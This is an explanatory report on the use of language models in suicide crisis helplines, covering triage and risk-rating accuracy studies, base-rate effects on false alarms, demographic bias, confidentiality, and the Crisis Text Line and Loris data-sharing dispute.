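# Privacy, Interpretability and Human Review of Language Models in Crisis Helplines

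## How helplines work and where language models are used

A crisis helpline is a service in which trained people answer calls, texts or chats from people in distress, many of whom are thinking about suicide. Most helplines are free, and many run day and night. Counsellors may be paid or volunteer, and range from university students to trained therapists. Some helplines have begun to use large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The models rank waiting contacts, rate how likely a help-seeker is to attempt suicide, draft replies for counsellors, and score or summarise finished conversations.

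Helplines that use models in these ways have to keep what help-seekers tell them confidential. Staff have to be able to see why a model rated a conversation as it did, which researchers call interpretability. People also have to review the model's conclusions, because a wrong one can delay help for someone in danger or send police to someone who didn't need them.

### Demand and unanswered contacts

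The fullest public figures come from the United States, where the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline connects more than 200 independent centres under one number. *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026), from the US health policy research organisation KFF, reports 23.3 million contacts between the launch in July 2022 and March 2026, of which 15.8 million were calls. Since late 2025, monthly contacts have often approached or exceeded 700,000. Volume in March 2026 was 15% higher than a year earlier and nearly 50% higher than two years earlier. These figures undercount national demand because only about 200 of 573 US hotline centres belonged to the network in 2024.

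According to *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor, counsellors answered about 90% of 988 calls in September 2025, up from about 83% in July 2022. About 46,000 of the 460,264 calls that September went unanswered. GAO describes these as abandoned, meaning that the line disconnected before a counsellor answered. They include calls cut off by technical faults and calls from people who changed their minds, as well as those from people who gave up waiting.

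Texts and chats are answered less consistently. Between July 2022 and September 2025, the monthly answer rate ranged from about 82% to 100% for texts and from about 70% to 99% for chats. The average wait for a text ranged from 44 seconds in the best month to more than 12 minutes in the worst. Answer rates were far lower in 2020, when the network's predecessor answered only about 30% of chats and 56% of texts, according to *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*, a 2023 paper on finding urgent messages. Queues are now a problem mostly during bad weeks and surges.

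Staffing is the main limit. About three in four centres reported shortages in a 2025 survey that KFF cites. Conversations are also getting longer in some places, and a counsellor in a long conversation cannot take the next one. In New Zealand, Whakarongorau Aotearoa's *Funding boost welcomed as complexity of mental health calls continues to rise* (2026) reports that average call length has risen by around 50% since its 1737 line began. In Ireland, Casey's *Helpline spunout.ie reports rise in AI chatbot referrals of young people* (2026) reports that chatbots were sending more young people to a text helpline, and that these young people were in greater distress and took longer to calm.

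### One conversation, from queue to record

Callum, an invented help-seeker, is 22 and works in the only pharmacy in a small town. At twenty to midnight on a Thursday, he texts a helpline to say that he can't see himself getting past Saturday.

His message joins a queue. On 988, a text normally goes by area code to a portal where any free counsellor in that state can take it. After about five minutes without an answer (two minutes for a call), the system passes the contact to a national backup centre. Althoff, Clark and Leskovec (2016), in *Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations*, studied 80,885 conversations at a text helpline where counsellors chose from a queue, and found that counsellors took the topmost request about 60% of the time. Counsellors also averaged nearly two open conversations at once, so the one who picks up Callum's text is probably talking to somebody else as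 well.

She introduces herself, asks what has been going on, and after a few exchanges turns to the risk questions. *Text Psychometrics* (Low, Mair and colleagues, 2026) describes the order used by Crisis Text Line, a large US text helpline. Its counsellors ask whether the person has thoughts of suicide, then a plan, then the means to carry it out, and then an intention to act within 48 hours. Callum says yes to the first two. He writes that he has the means at work and will be alone there on Saturday evening, which is within the 48 hours and is the anniversary of his brother's death.

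*A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk*, a 2023 study of text counselling, reports that guidelines suggest at least three risk questions but counsellors often leave them out. Some helplines therefore make the risk assessment compulsory. VIA LINK, the main 988 operator in Louisiana, requires a standard assessment whenever a help-seeker shows suicidal behaviour or reports suicidal thoughts from the past 24 hours, according to *Temperature extremes contribute to suicide-related help-seeking through multiple pathways*.

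Because of Callum's answers, the counsellor consults a supervisor, a senior worker who advises on high-risk conversations. The supervisor reads the exchange while the counsellor keeps Callum talking. *Suicidal Ideation Among Children and Young Adults* describes how the German youth service krisenchat fills this role with an on-call team of doctors, psychotherapists, psychologists and social workers, available at any hour.

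Ideally, Callum and the counsellor then write a safety plan, a short list of what he will do if the thoughts return, whom he will contact and how he will keep away from the means. He agrees to swap his Saturday shift and spend the evening with his aunt. If he refuses and the danger looks immediate, the helpline may send police or an ambulance as an emergency intervention, sometimes without his consent.

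Afterwards he gets a text asking whether he feels better, the same or worse. Few people answer such questions. Althoff and colleagues had a usable reply for 19.2% of their conversations, so helplines rarely learn how a conversation turned out. Some helplines also follow up later. Côté and Lane (2024) report in *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Suicide.ca, Quebec’s Digital Suicide Prevention Strategy Platform* that counsellors at suicide.ca, the Quebec government's online prevention service, can arrange an email for around the time of a difficult event, such as a court date.

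After the conversation, the counsellor files a report with the main issue and the level of risk. At Talk Suicide Canada, the forerunner of that country's 9-8-8 line, the record of a conversation routinely held the phone number, age, gender, province, length of contact, outcome of the risk assessment, counsellor's notes and transcript. Its terms of service allowed it to de-identify records by removing or replacing details that point to a person, and to share them with researchers who had ethics approval, according to *Developing Recommendations to Improve Crisis Line Supports for Public Safety Personnel*.

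### What a large language model is

Software for flagging worrying messages is older than large language models. The simplest kind is a keyword filter, which compares each message with a list of words and phrases. The matching phrase fully explains why a message was flagged. But keyword filters are brittle. In an example from Low and colleagues, a list that contains "suicide attempt" misses "attempted suicide". Most such lists would also miss Callum's first message, which contains no alarming words.

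Earlier classifiers instead learn from conversations, often thousands of them, that people have labelled as high or low risk. Developers use these to train a model to score a conversation's risk from its wording. Such a model can pick up combinations of words that nobody thought to list, but it performs only that task, and its scores may be unreliable on conversations unlike those it learned from.

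A large language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, then adjust it using people's judgements of its answers. De Choudhury, Pendse and Kumar (2023), in *Benefits and Harms of Large Language Models in Digital Mental Health*, contrast it with older chatbots, which could only follow a script. Helpline staff can write an instruction in ordinary language, attach a transcript and get back a risk rating, a summary or a draft reply, without first collecting labelled examples. The model may well connect "getting past Saturday" with a date for a suicide. It will also give written reasons for its rating if asked, but those reasons are more generated text and may not reflect what produced the rating, which is a real disadvantage compared with the keyword list.

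### The four points where a model can enter

A model can order the queue before anyone reads Callum's message. It assigns him a priority based on that message and perhaps his answers to a short survey. The queue software acts on the priority, or a counsellor does by taking the conversation at the top. Deciding who gets an answer first is called triage, and the argument for it is that a first-come, first-served queue can leave an urgent message waiting behind less urgent ones. If the model ranks Callum too low or others too high, he waits longer and may leave before anyone has read his message. When counsellors are free, the order hardly matters.

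Helplines can triage people without a language model. Suicide.ca asks people at risk whether they are planning an attempt in the coming minutes or hours. Those who answer "yes" join the queue with a priority rating, and those who answer "no" or "unsure" go on to a standard questionnaire about suicidal thoughts. Staff can explain every position in such a queue, but Côté and Lane found that one triage question involving personal information made a substantial number of people drop out. A model that works from the opening message would spare help-seekers the form, but its ranking would not follow a rule that anybody can check.

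During a conversation, a model can rate risk from the transcript so far and alert staff when the rating passes a set threshold. For telephone calls, software must first turn speech into text. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) describes a system that transcribes calls and removes identifying details inside the service, so that recordings never leave it. The counsellor and supervisor act on the flag. A missed risk is most dangerous when a counsellor busy with two conversations has come to treat the absence of a flag as reassurance. A mistaken flag takes a supervisor away from someone else and, at worst, contributes to an unnecessary emergency intervention.

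The third use is drafting replies. The model receives the conversation, usually along with the helpline's own guidance, and suggests a message that the counsellor may send, edit or discard. If the counsellor catches a poor suggestion, she loses a few seconds. If she misses it, the person seeking help receives a clumsy or unsafe message that they believe she wrote for them.

The last point at which models are used comes after the conversation has ended. The model receives the complete transcript, often with the counsellor's notes, and produces a summary, a risk score or a mark for the counsellor's work. *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings*, a 2025 study, used a model in this way on 100 finished transcripts from a German youth helpline. Models are appealing here because there is so much text to read. Young people in the moderate-risk group sent a median of 158 messages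 and received a median of 110 from counsellors. Supervisors, trainers and researchers act on the results, usually with time to check them. Errors at this stage do harm more slowly, but they last. A summary that leaves out Saturday will mislead the next counsellor if Callum texts again on Friday, and an unfair mark stays in a volunteer's file.

### Counting the errors

Four measures describe how often a system that flags conversations is right. Suppose a model processes 1,000 conversations, of which 90 are truly high-risk. That share is close to the one in Low and colleagues' test set, where 206 of 2,358 conversations ended with emergency services. The other counts in this example are invented.

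| | High-risk | Not high-risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 72 | 91 | 163 |
| Not flagged | 18 | 819 | 837 |
| Total | 90 | 910 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true high-risk cases that the system flags (72 of 90, or 80%). Specificity is the share of the remaining cases that it leaves unflagged (819 of 910, or 90%). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are truly high-risk (72 of 163, or 44%). The F1 score is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value, which is twice their product divided by their sum. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0.57 here.

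Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common high risk is. If only 10 of the 1,000 conversations were high-risk, the same model would flag 8 of those 10 and 99 of the other 990, so about 7% of the flags a supervisor checked would be right. Low and colleagues drew their conversations from a selected sample, and the share of high-risk conversations among all those a helpline receives is probably lower than 9%.

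To decide which conversations were truly high-risk, researchers generally use the counsellor's rating, an expert's later rating or whether the helpline called emergency services. All three record what staff judged or did, so they don't show what the help-seeker would have done.

### How the requirements conflict

Suppose a model flagged Callum's conversation on Thursday night, and on Monday a quality reviewer wants to know whether it was right to. To protect him, the helpline has removed names, places, workplaces and dates from the stored transcript. The reviewer can see that Callum will be alone at a workplace on a date, but not that the workplace gave him the means or that the date put the danger within 48 hours, so the rating looks like an overreaction. If the helpline had kept those details, almost anyone from the town would recognise him as the young man at the pharmacy whose brother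 died.

Interpretability has the same difficulty. A useful explanation points to the words behind the rating, and those words identify him. If the flag quotes them, they are stored in an alert and a system log as well as in the transcript, possibly on another company's computers. An explanation that mentions only "means and timeframe" is safer to share, but nobody can check whether it is right.

The conflict is sharper at some points than at others. On Thursday night the counsellor and supervisor need the full text and already have it, so hiding it from them would protect nobody. The main concern then is where else the text goes. The best-performing language models mostly run on their makers' servers, which Low and colleagues note may rule them out for highly sensitive data. Models that a helpline can run on its own computers avoid that transfer but tend to perform less well. By Monday the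 danger has passed, and reviewers, trainers and researchers may also read the text. The case for hiding details is then much stronger, but hiding them also does more damage to the review.

### How little is known about adoption

Nobody knows how many helplines use AI at any of these points, according to *Exploring Applications of AI in the Crisis Line Sector* (Crawford, Earle and colleagues, 2026). The paper is a protocol for a scoping review, a study that maps the existing research on a subject. The researchers found 4,685 records and had 3,380 left to screen after removing duplicates. They expected to finish screening in September 2026 and to have results by winter 2027.

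The figure of 3,380 counts database hits for terms to do with helplines and AI, not systems, and many of the hits will turn out to be irrelevant. The review should still be valuable, because the team plans to record whether each system is in development, on trial or in routine use, and whether it acts alone or with a person involved. It covers only primary research available in English, so it will probably miss a helpline that buys a product and publishes no study of it. Announcements are a poor substitute for studies. Whakarongorau Aotearoa, for example, lists an "AI-powered Welcome Service" among its new initiatives, which suggests adoption but doesn't show how well the service works.

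Somewhat more is known about what people think of using AI in helplines. Crawford and colleagues cite research in which help-seekers feared that AI would replace human contact, and another study in which helpline workers were broadly favourable but worried that AI-supported conversations would feel dehumanising. They also cite an earlier review of language models in suicide prevention, which found that only a third of the studies discussed ethics.

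## How accurately models rate suicide risk from conversations

A language model can read a text conversation such as Callum's directly, but a telephone call has to go through several steps before a model can rate it, and each step can lose information.

### From recording to rating

Crisis calls are hard for speech-recognition software to transcribe. The recordings in the Lebanese study *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* contained dialect, crying, broken speech and overlapping voices, and the study did not measure how many words the software got wrong.

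Transcripts can be very long. Some researchers give the model the whole transcript, while others use software to select relevant passages or summarise the call in stages. If the software omits a remark that could indicate suicide risk, such as a mention of plans for Saturday, the model rates the conversation without it.

The simplest way to get a rating is to prompt the model with a written instruction, with or without a few worked examples. The model can also be fine-tuned, which means training it further on conversations that people have already labelled. Fine-tuning can make a large difference. In the Lebanese test set, a model built for Arabic found none of the 18 high-risk calls with only a prompt and 12 of them after fine-tuning.

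The rating is usually a label, such as "high risk" or "not high risk". With only a label, the helpline cannot choose how cautious the system should be. If the software also gives a score, such as the probability the model assigns to answering "yes", staff can lower the threshold for a flag and accept more false alarms to get fewer misses.

### PsyCrisisBench

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Crisis Detection* (Deng, Rao and colleagues, 2025) tested 64 models on calls to the Hangzhou Psychological Assistance Hotline, a free 24-hour helpline in China. The test set, PsyCrisisBench, has 540 transcripts from 2023. Half come from high-risk calls, which the researchers matched with 270 other calls by time, gender, marital status and type of call. The average call lasted 33 minutes and ran to about 6,500 words.

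Each model answered four yes/no questions about each transcript: whether the help-seeker was depressed, had suicidal thoughts, had a suicide plan, and was at high risk overall. All 64 models did the task with instructions alone, and the 38 that could take in enough text also did it with four worked examples. For comparison, two trained counsellors read 270 transcripts each and answered the same questions.

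| Question | Best model (F1) | Counsellors (F1) | Answering "yes" every time (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood | 0.709 | 0.729 | 0.60 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 0.880 | 0.910 | 0.72 |
| Suicide plan | 0.779 | 0.772 | 0.53 |
| High risk overall | 0.907 | 0.897 | 0.67 |

The last column is calculated from the share of calls with each label, and it shows that an F1 score of 0.7 for mood means little. The gaps between models and counsellors are small, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap on all four questions. The model column slightly overstates performance because it takes the highest score on each question after testing, whereas a helpline has to choose one model beforehand. Choosing one model may lower the scores only modestly, since QwQ-32B, the open model that did best on overall risk, scored 0.869 on suicidal thoughts and 0.773 on plans.

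The comparison doesn't show that models now rate risk as well as counsellors do. The two counsellors don't normally work from text, and Deng and colleagues suggest that they may have missed details in such long transcripts. The correct answers came from a questionnaire that the helpline's staff completed after each call, with a scoring rule for overall risk. The test therefore measured how closely the models and the two counsellors matched the judgement of staff who had access to the live conversation, so a model could not outperform those staff even where their judgement was wrong.

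The transcripts also contain much of the assessment. Rao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Automating multi-label crisis detection in psychological support hotlines with pre-trained models*, explain that Hangzhou's counsellors use the questionnaire to guide the conversation, so the transcript a model reads often includes the risk questions and the caller's answers. Once Callum has told his counsellor about the means and the date, recognising high risk mostly requires not overlooking what he said. A model that can do this is useful in a long conversation or a hurried shift, but its accuracy on such transcripts is much weaker evidence of how well it would rank his opening message in the queue, or notice danger when nobody has asked about it.

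All the models in PsyCrisisBench date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released stronger ones. The 2026 studies of real helpline calls described below also used models from 2025 or earlier to make the ratings, so their scores probably understate how well current models would do on the same text.

### Tone of voice

Transcription removes sobbing, hesitation and flatness of voice. Deng and colleagues think this partly explains the poor scores on mood. The lost sound can't be the whole explanation, because a small model they fine-tuned on text from the previous year's calls scored 0.805, much higher than the counsellors who read the transcripts. Part of the difficulty was probably learning what this helpline counts as depression.

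Rao and colleagues tested directly whether the sound of a call helps models rate risk, using 1,057 calls from the same helpline. Their best purpose-built text classifier reached an F1 score of about 0.80 for high risk. When they added audio, the system learned to give nearly all the weight to the text, and accuracy did not improve significantly. The researchers suggest that almost everyone who calls a crisis line sounds distressed, so distress in the voice does little to distinguish callers in immediate danger from the rest. Their models used only the help-seeker's side of the call, which may be one reason the scores were lower than those in PsyCrisisBench.

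Chiba, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Speech-based Psychological Crisis Assessment using LLMs*, found that adding notes about vocal cues to call transcripts slightly improved crisis ratings. They used 154 calls to a Chinese helpline, about 100 hours in all, which two senior assessors had classified as no crisis, low crisis or medium-to-high crisis. A speech model inserted notes such as "trembling voice" at the matching points in the transcript, and a fine-tuned text model rated the result. The average F1 score across the three levels was 0.802 with the notes and 0.761 without them. Standard acoustic measurements alone gave 0.471, and a speech model fine-tuned directly on the audio gave 0.551.

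The gain from the notes is about six calls out of 154. Scores varied by more than that depending on which of the five parts of the data was used for testing, so the gain could be due to chance. The two studies suggest that models get most of the information they use from the words. Counsellors may still hear things that neither system picked up.

### Between low risk and emergency

A yes/no question doesn't show how a model handles intermediate cases. *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings in automated suicide risk* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compared a model with four specialist counsellors at krisenchat, the German youth helpline. The counsellors independently scored 100 chat histories on a 16-item scale of suicide risk factors. The sample had 25 histories at each of four risk levels, and all came from girls and young women aged 14 or over.

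The model was Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from late 2023, which worked from selected passages. With worked examples and the least random setting, it correctly classified 50% of low-risk histories, 42% of moderate-risk, 48% of high-risk and 31% of very-high-risk histories. Without examples, it correctly classified only 6% of the very-high-risk histories. Some of its reasoning was illogical. One response included the statement "the patient confirms having a plan for suicide" but still concluded that the person had expressed no current suicidal ideation.

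These results are poor, but the 31% figure counts a very-high-risk history rated "high" as a miss, so the model did not necessarily rate the others as safe. The counsellors did not always agree with each other either, scoring 0.91 for low risk but only 0.63 for high risk on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Mixtral is now a weak model, so the study is better evidence that intermediate risk is hard to grade than of how well a current model would grade it.

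Newer models make a different kind of mistake. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help write 112 psychiatric cases, ranging from routine care to emergencies needing immediate assessment. Each chatbot received each case as a single message containing all the relevant facts and chose one of four levels of urgency. Fourteen of the 15 chatbots came out between March 2025 and March 2026.

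The chatbots rated 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%) too low, though all 23 answers still recommended assessment within 24 to 48 hours. Of their 786 wrong answers, 763 (97.1%) rated the case as more urgent than intended. They labelled nearly half of the cases that could wait a day or two as emergencies, and correctly rated only 19.6% of the cases due for assessment within a week. Asking the chatbots how sure they were didn't help identify the missed emergencies, because they reported high confidence in all 23.

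Much of the error came from where each chatbot set its cut-offs for urgency. The chatbots ranked the cases in a similar order, and when Weilnhammer and colleagues shifted each one's cut-offs, accuracy rose without more missed emergencies. A helpline could make the same kind of adjustment using its own past conversations. However, the test differed considerably from helpline work. The cases were synthetic and covered psychosis, eating disorders and confusion as well as suicide, and the chatbots did not have to draw the facts out of a frightened person one message at a time.

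### Recognising risk and predicting suicide

All these studies test whether a model recognises the risk in what people have already disclosed. Predicting whether somebody will later attempt suicide is a separate and much harder task.

*Deep Learning and Large Language Models for Audio and Text Analysis* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-4 could predict suicidal behaviour from calls to a Beijing helpline. The helpline's counsellors ring people back over the following months and ask whether they have attempted suicide. A small model summarised each call, and GPT-4 made a prediction from the summary. The test set had 46 help-seekers, 20 of whom had gone on to suicidal behaviour. Given worked examples, GPT-4 identified 18 of the 20 and wrongly flagged 10 of the other 26, for an F1 score of 0.75. The helpline's 12-factor scale scored 0.49.

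The test is too small to be strong evidence for the model's apparently large advantage. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4 runs from 0.59 to 0.87. The scale's percentages also fit a sample of 37 people, not 46, so the two methods don't seem to have been tested on exactly the same cases. In the test group, 43% had gone on to suicidal behaviour, a far higher share than would be found among everyone who contacts any helpline.

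Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records. Sensitivity ranged from 45% to 82% and specificity from 91% to 95%. At realistic rates of suicide and self-harm, only 6% to 17% of the people classed as high-risk went on to harm themselves or die by suicide. The researchers conclude that the algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. Most of the algorithms used health records, which lack the personal detail of a conversation, so a model that reads conversations might do better. The only evidence for this so far is one test on 46 people.

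### When high risk is rare

Half of the calls in PsyCrisisBench are high-risk by design, but its 270 high-risk calls came from 21,527 calls to the helpline, a rate of about 1.25%. Suppose a model has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. On a sample that is half high-risk, its F1 score would be 0.90, close to the best result for overall risk. At the helpline's actual rate, 125 of every 10,000 calls would be high-risk. The model would flag about 112 of these and miss about 13. It would also wrongly flag 10% of the other 9,875, or about 988 calls. A supervisor who reviewed all 1,100 flagged calls would find that about one in ten was high-risk.

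| Share of calls that are high-risk | True flags per 10,000 calls | False flags per 10,000 calls | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (PsyCrisisBench) | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
| 14.7% (a US text service) | 1,323 | 853 | 61% |
| 1.25% (Hangzhou, all calls) | 112 | 988 | 10% |

The model is equally good in every row, but its F1 score falls from 0.90 in the top row to 0.18 in the bottom row. Specificity would have to reach almost 99% for half the flags in Hangzhou to be right. The 21,527 calls include silent calls, harassment and requests for information, so high risk is somewhat more common among genuine conversations. Rao and colleagues put the rate at 1.5% and tested their own text classifier in a simulation at that rate. Sensitivity and overall accuracy both stayed at about 79%, but those figures imply that only about one flag in 19 was right.

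Flags can still be useful when only one in ten is right, because a supervisor who opened calls at random without the model would find high risk about once in 80 tries. Flags this accurate are a reasonable way to decide which transcripts to read first, but they are much too unreliable to justify sending the police.

The middle row uses the rate at SafeUT, a text service in the western United States, where counsellors rated 14.7% of conversations above low risk. *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk among text-based crisis counseling* (Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues, 2023) tested an older classifier on conversations with this natural mix of risk levels. The classifier found 62% of the higher-risk conversations, and about 60% of the conversations it flagged were higher-risk. The researchers re-read the 32 conversations it had apparently missed and decided that 15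 were actually lower-risk. Some of the errors these studies attribute to models are therefore probably labelling errors.

High specificity is easier to reach when most of the text has nothing to do with distress. *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* covers 171,468 entries from 22 teenagers, of which 0.44% concerned suicide. GPT-4o mini found 86% of the suicide-related entries, and its F1 score of 0.51 implies that about 36% of its flags were correct. A list of words and phrases adapted to how teenagers write found the same share, and 57% of its flags were correct. Helplines have a harder task because many people who contact them are in distress but not in immediate danger.

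### Languages, ages and minority groups

A model can be accurate overall and still work badly for one group of help-seekers. The main figures from Hangzhou, Beijing and Lebanon combine all help-seekers, and krisenchat's cover only girls and young women. These figures can't show whether a model misses suicide risk more often in men than in women, or more often in members of a minority.

The effect of language has been tested most directly. In the Lebanese study, researchers fine-tuned models on Arabic transcripts and on English translations of the same calls. The main English model found 16 of the 18 high-risk calls and raised 6 false alarms among the other 42. Its Arabic counterpart found 12 and raised 3 false alarms. With so few calls, that difference could easily be due to chance. The comparison also left out 29 calls with faulty or incomplete translations, which a working helpline would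 still have to handle. In Hangzhou, translating the transcripts into English lowered QwQ-32B's F1 score for overall risk only slightly, from 0.907 to 0.891. Translation may therefore work where no good model exists in the local language, but neither study tested callers who switch languages mid-call or translation during live calls.

People of different ages and genders also express risk differently. In *Explainable AI for suicide risk detection*, Grimland, Liberman and colleagues (2025) analysed 17,564 Hebrew chats with Sahar, an Israeli helpline, by counting phrases linked to 20 themes such as hopelessness. Expressions of loneliness were associated with suicidal thoughts among women but not significantly among men, for whom a sense of not belonging was a stronger sign. Mentions of an earlier suicide attempt were the strongest sign at every age, and most of all among those aged 10 to 17.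 Grimland and colleagues did not formally test the differences between men and women or report error rates by group. More than two-thirds of the chats came from women, so a model trained on such data could easily learn women's warning signs better than men's.

*Large language models in adolescent suicide prevention* describes young people's suicidal communication as often indirect and sensitive to the immediate social context, which may make their risk easier to miss. In one of the Beijing cases, for example, a 13-year-old girl talked about feeling helpless and asked why her parents had had children, but she never said that she wanted to die. The counsellor and the model both judged that she was not at high risk, and the follow-up calls showed that both were wrong.

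The nearest evidence on ethnicity and religion comes from outside helplines. Researchers can test for bias by changing only who a message seems to come from. *HALF* (2025), a set of fairness tests, does this with social media posts about suicide. A model removes signs of identity, and a template then adds 18 combinations of gender, ethnicity and age. If the rating changes, the added identity is the likely cause.

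Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, similarly used paired scenarios to test 11 models that set priorities for police calls. Across 19,800 answers, bias appeared mainly when the facts of a call left its urgency unclear. Signs of a person's religion had the largest effect, followed by gender and race. Gender bias was much stronger in Mandarin and racial bias in English, so a model that passes a fairness test in one language may fail it in another. If helpline models behave the same way, bias would have little effect on how they rate Callum's answers to the risk questions, but could have much more on how they rate his first message, which mentions neither suicide nor a plan.

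## Confidentiality, consent and the reuse of helpline conversations

Even a very accurate model can rate only what help-seekers are willing to say, and that depends partly on who they think will find out.

### What helplines promise

One of the first US suicide hotlines was a single phone in the basement of a San Francisco tattoo parlour in the early 1960s. Its founder, Bernard Mayes, wanted to offer "unconditional listening" from an "anonymous ear", according to Leigh, Latty and colleagues in *The Problem with 988*. People could talk about wanting to die without fearing that the listener would have them committed to hospital.

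Helplines now usually promise confidentiality with exceptions. According to the privacy notice of Shout (2026), a UK text helpline, volunteers cannot see a help-seeker's phone number, and conversations stay confidential unless staff fear for someone's safety. Crisis Text Line's *Privacy Policy* (2026) allows the charity to give identifying details to emergency services to prevent death or serious injury, to local authorities when someone reports child abuse, and to courts that order disclosure.

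Callum has good reason to want such a promise. If his employer learned what he told the counsellor, he could lose his job, and the news would spread in a small town.

Some people don't trust helplines' promise of confidentiality. Leigh and colleagues surveyed 210 people who had lived through mental health crises and interviewed 26. Some avoided helplines altogether because a call might bring the police. Others called but weighed how much they could safely disclose. One described the risk questions as "this gate that you have to pass" to get help. Leigh and colleagues call for an end to emergency intervention without consent. Trans Lifeline, a US helpline for transgender people, helped fund their study. The study is good evidence that this fear exists, but not of how common it is.

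### Who can read a conversation

Adding a model can add readers, depending on where the model runs and who maintains it.

| Reader | What they may see | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Counsellor | The conversation as it happens | Answering the help-seeker |
| Supervisor | Live and finished conversations | Advice on risk, checks on quality |
| Software vendor | Stored messages and contact details, when its staff fix faults | Running the helpline's platform |
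| Model provider | Any text the helpline sends to the model, and the model's output | Ratings, summaries and draft replies |
| Researchers | Usually de-identified records | Studies of distress or of the service |
| Police and ambulance crews | Contact details, location and the reason for concern | Emergency intervention |

More people and organisations can have access to a help-seeker's information than the help-seeker would guess. Technical staff in New Zealand and the United States sometimes have access to the personal information of people who text Shout, and Crisis Text Line supplies the software that orders Shout's queue. Anyone who contacts Crisis Text Line through WhatsApp also gives information to WhatsApp. Both helplines' notices permit sharing with "service providers", but neither names a company that supplies a language model, so Callum could not learn from either notice whether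 such a company would receive his messages.

### Uses beyond the conversation

A helpline has to store messages to provide its service, because one counsellor may hand a conversation to another, or a help-seeker may return to it hours later. Using the record for anything other than helping that person is called secondary use.

The mildest kind of reuse is improving the service. Supervisors reread conversations to give counsellors feedback, and trainers use them to teach new volunteers. In *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (boyd, 2022), danah boyd, a technology researcher and founding member of the charity's board, argues that it would have been unethical not to learn from past conversations in this way, even without explicit consent. Research is further removed from the service because the people who benefit may have no connection to the helpline.

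Helplines can train models on conversations for several purposes. Shout used anonymised conversations to build an artificial texter that its volunteers can practise with, which most people would probably see as close to ordinary staff training. But deleting a transcript is much easier than removing what a model learned from it, and a trained model can end up in a product unrelated to crisis support. The best-known dispute over secondary use concerned such a product.

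### Crisis Text Line and Loris

In February 2016, Crisis Text Line's instructions for researchers ruled out commercial use of its data with the words "Never ever ever." Timothy Reierson, a former volunteer who campaigned against the charity's data practices, writes in *Commentary on “Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships”* (2024) that the promise had gone from its website by the end of July 2017.

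A for-profit company called Loris.ai was formed that November. In January 2018 it obtained a licence for the charity's de-identified transcripts, which it planned to use to develop customer-service software. The charity owned part of the company, and the same person was chief executive of both.

According to the charity, Loris last accessed the data in early 2020. That June, staff raised serious concerns about how the charity was run, and boyd became chair of the board. The board froze the agreement but waited until 2022 to decide whether to end it. Reierson writes in his petition, *Ask Crisis Text Line to stop monetizing conversations as data*, that boyd emailed him in August 2021 to say that the board had already considered the issue and that his campaign could cause harm.

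The news site Politico reported the charity's data-sharing arrangement with Loris on 28 January 2022. BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship* recounts that Loris had advertised lessons from nearly 200 million messages as the core of its AI. The charity argued that help-seekers had consented, since an automatic reply to every first text pointed them to its terms. Those terms ran to about 50 paragraphs. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford University, told Politico that the charity might have legal consent, but questioned whether anyone in crisis had given "actual meaningful, emotional, fully understood consent".

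In *On Mental Health, Data, and Why Your Privacy Matters*, Crisis Text Line defended itself by saying that it had anonymised the data. The charity said that its software removed names, addresses, cities, phone numbers, social media handles and other identifying details, and that Loris was the only for-profit partner to receive data of this kind. It also noted that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US privacy group, had called the charity "a model steward of personal data".

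On 31 January EPIC (2022) objected to this use of its words, which came from a 2018 letter supporting the charity's request for access to phone location data in emergencies. EPIC had based its praise on a discussion of how the charity shared data with academics, not on a technical review, and the charity had not mentioned Loris, which already existed. EPIC also rejected the defence, arguing that it was wrong to extract commercial value from such conversations, however thoroughly the data was scrubbed.

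Anonymisation doesn't always work, but EPIC's objection would stand even if it did. Removing Callum's name and town makes it less likely that anyone will recognise him. But he wrote to the helpline to get through Saturday, and the helpline would still be using his words to help sell software.

On 31 January, Brendan Carr, a member of the US communications regulator, the FCC, wrote to the charity and Loris demanding that they stop sharing data, according to Popular Science's *One of the biggest suicide prevention hotlines amends its data-sharing practices*. He also warned that the arrangement could damage trust in other helplines, according to an essay in The Hedgehog Review (2022). The same day, the charity announced in *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* that it had ended the sharing and asked Loris to delete the data. In March, Carr asked the Federal Trade Commission,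 which handles consumer protection, to investigate how the charity obtained consent.

On the day the charity announced the end of the data sharing, boyd published an account of how a board that took privacy seriously had agreed to it. The board had turned down groups that wanted to buy the data outright. Loris would get the same controlled access to scrubbed data as academic researchers, and some members saw the company as a possible source of income. She voted in favour because she thought a company teaching counsellors' skills more widely might leave fewer people needing a crisis line. She writes that, knowing what she knows now, she would have voted against it.

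She argued that one person's conversation would help somebody else, and applied this first to training counsellors, then to ordering the queue, then to research, and finally to Loris. With Loris, those being helped included companies dealing with unhappy customers.

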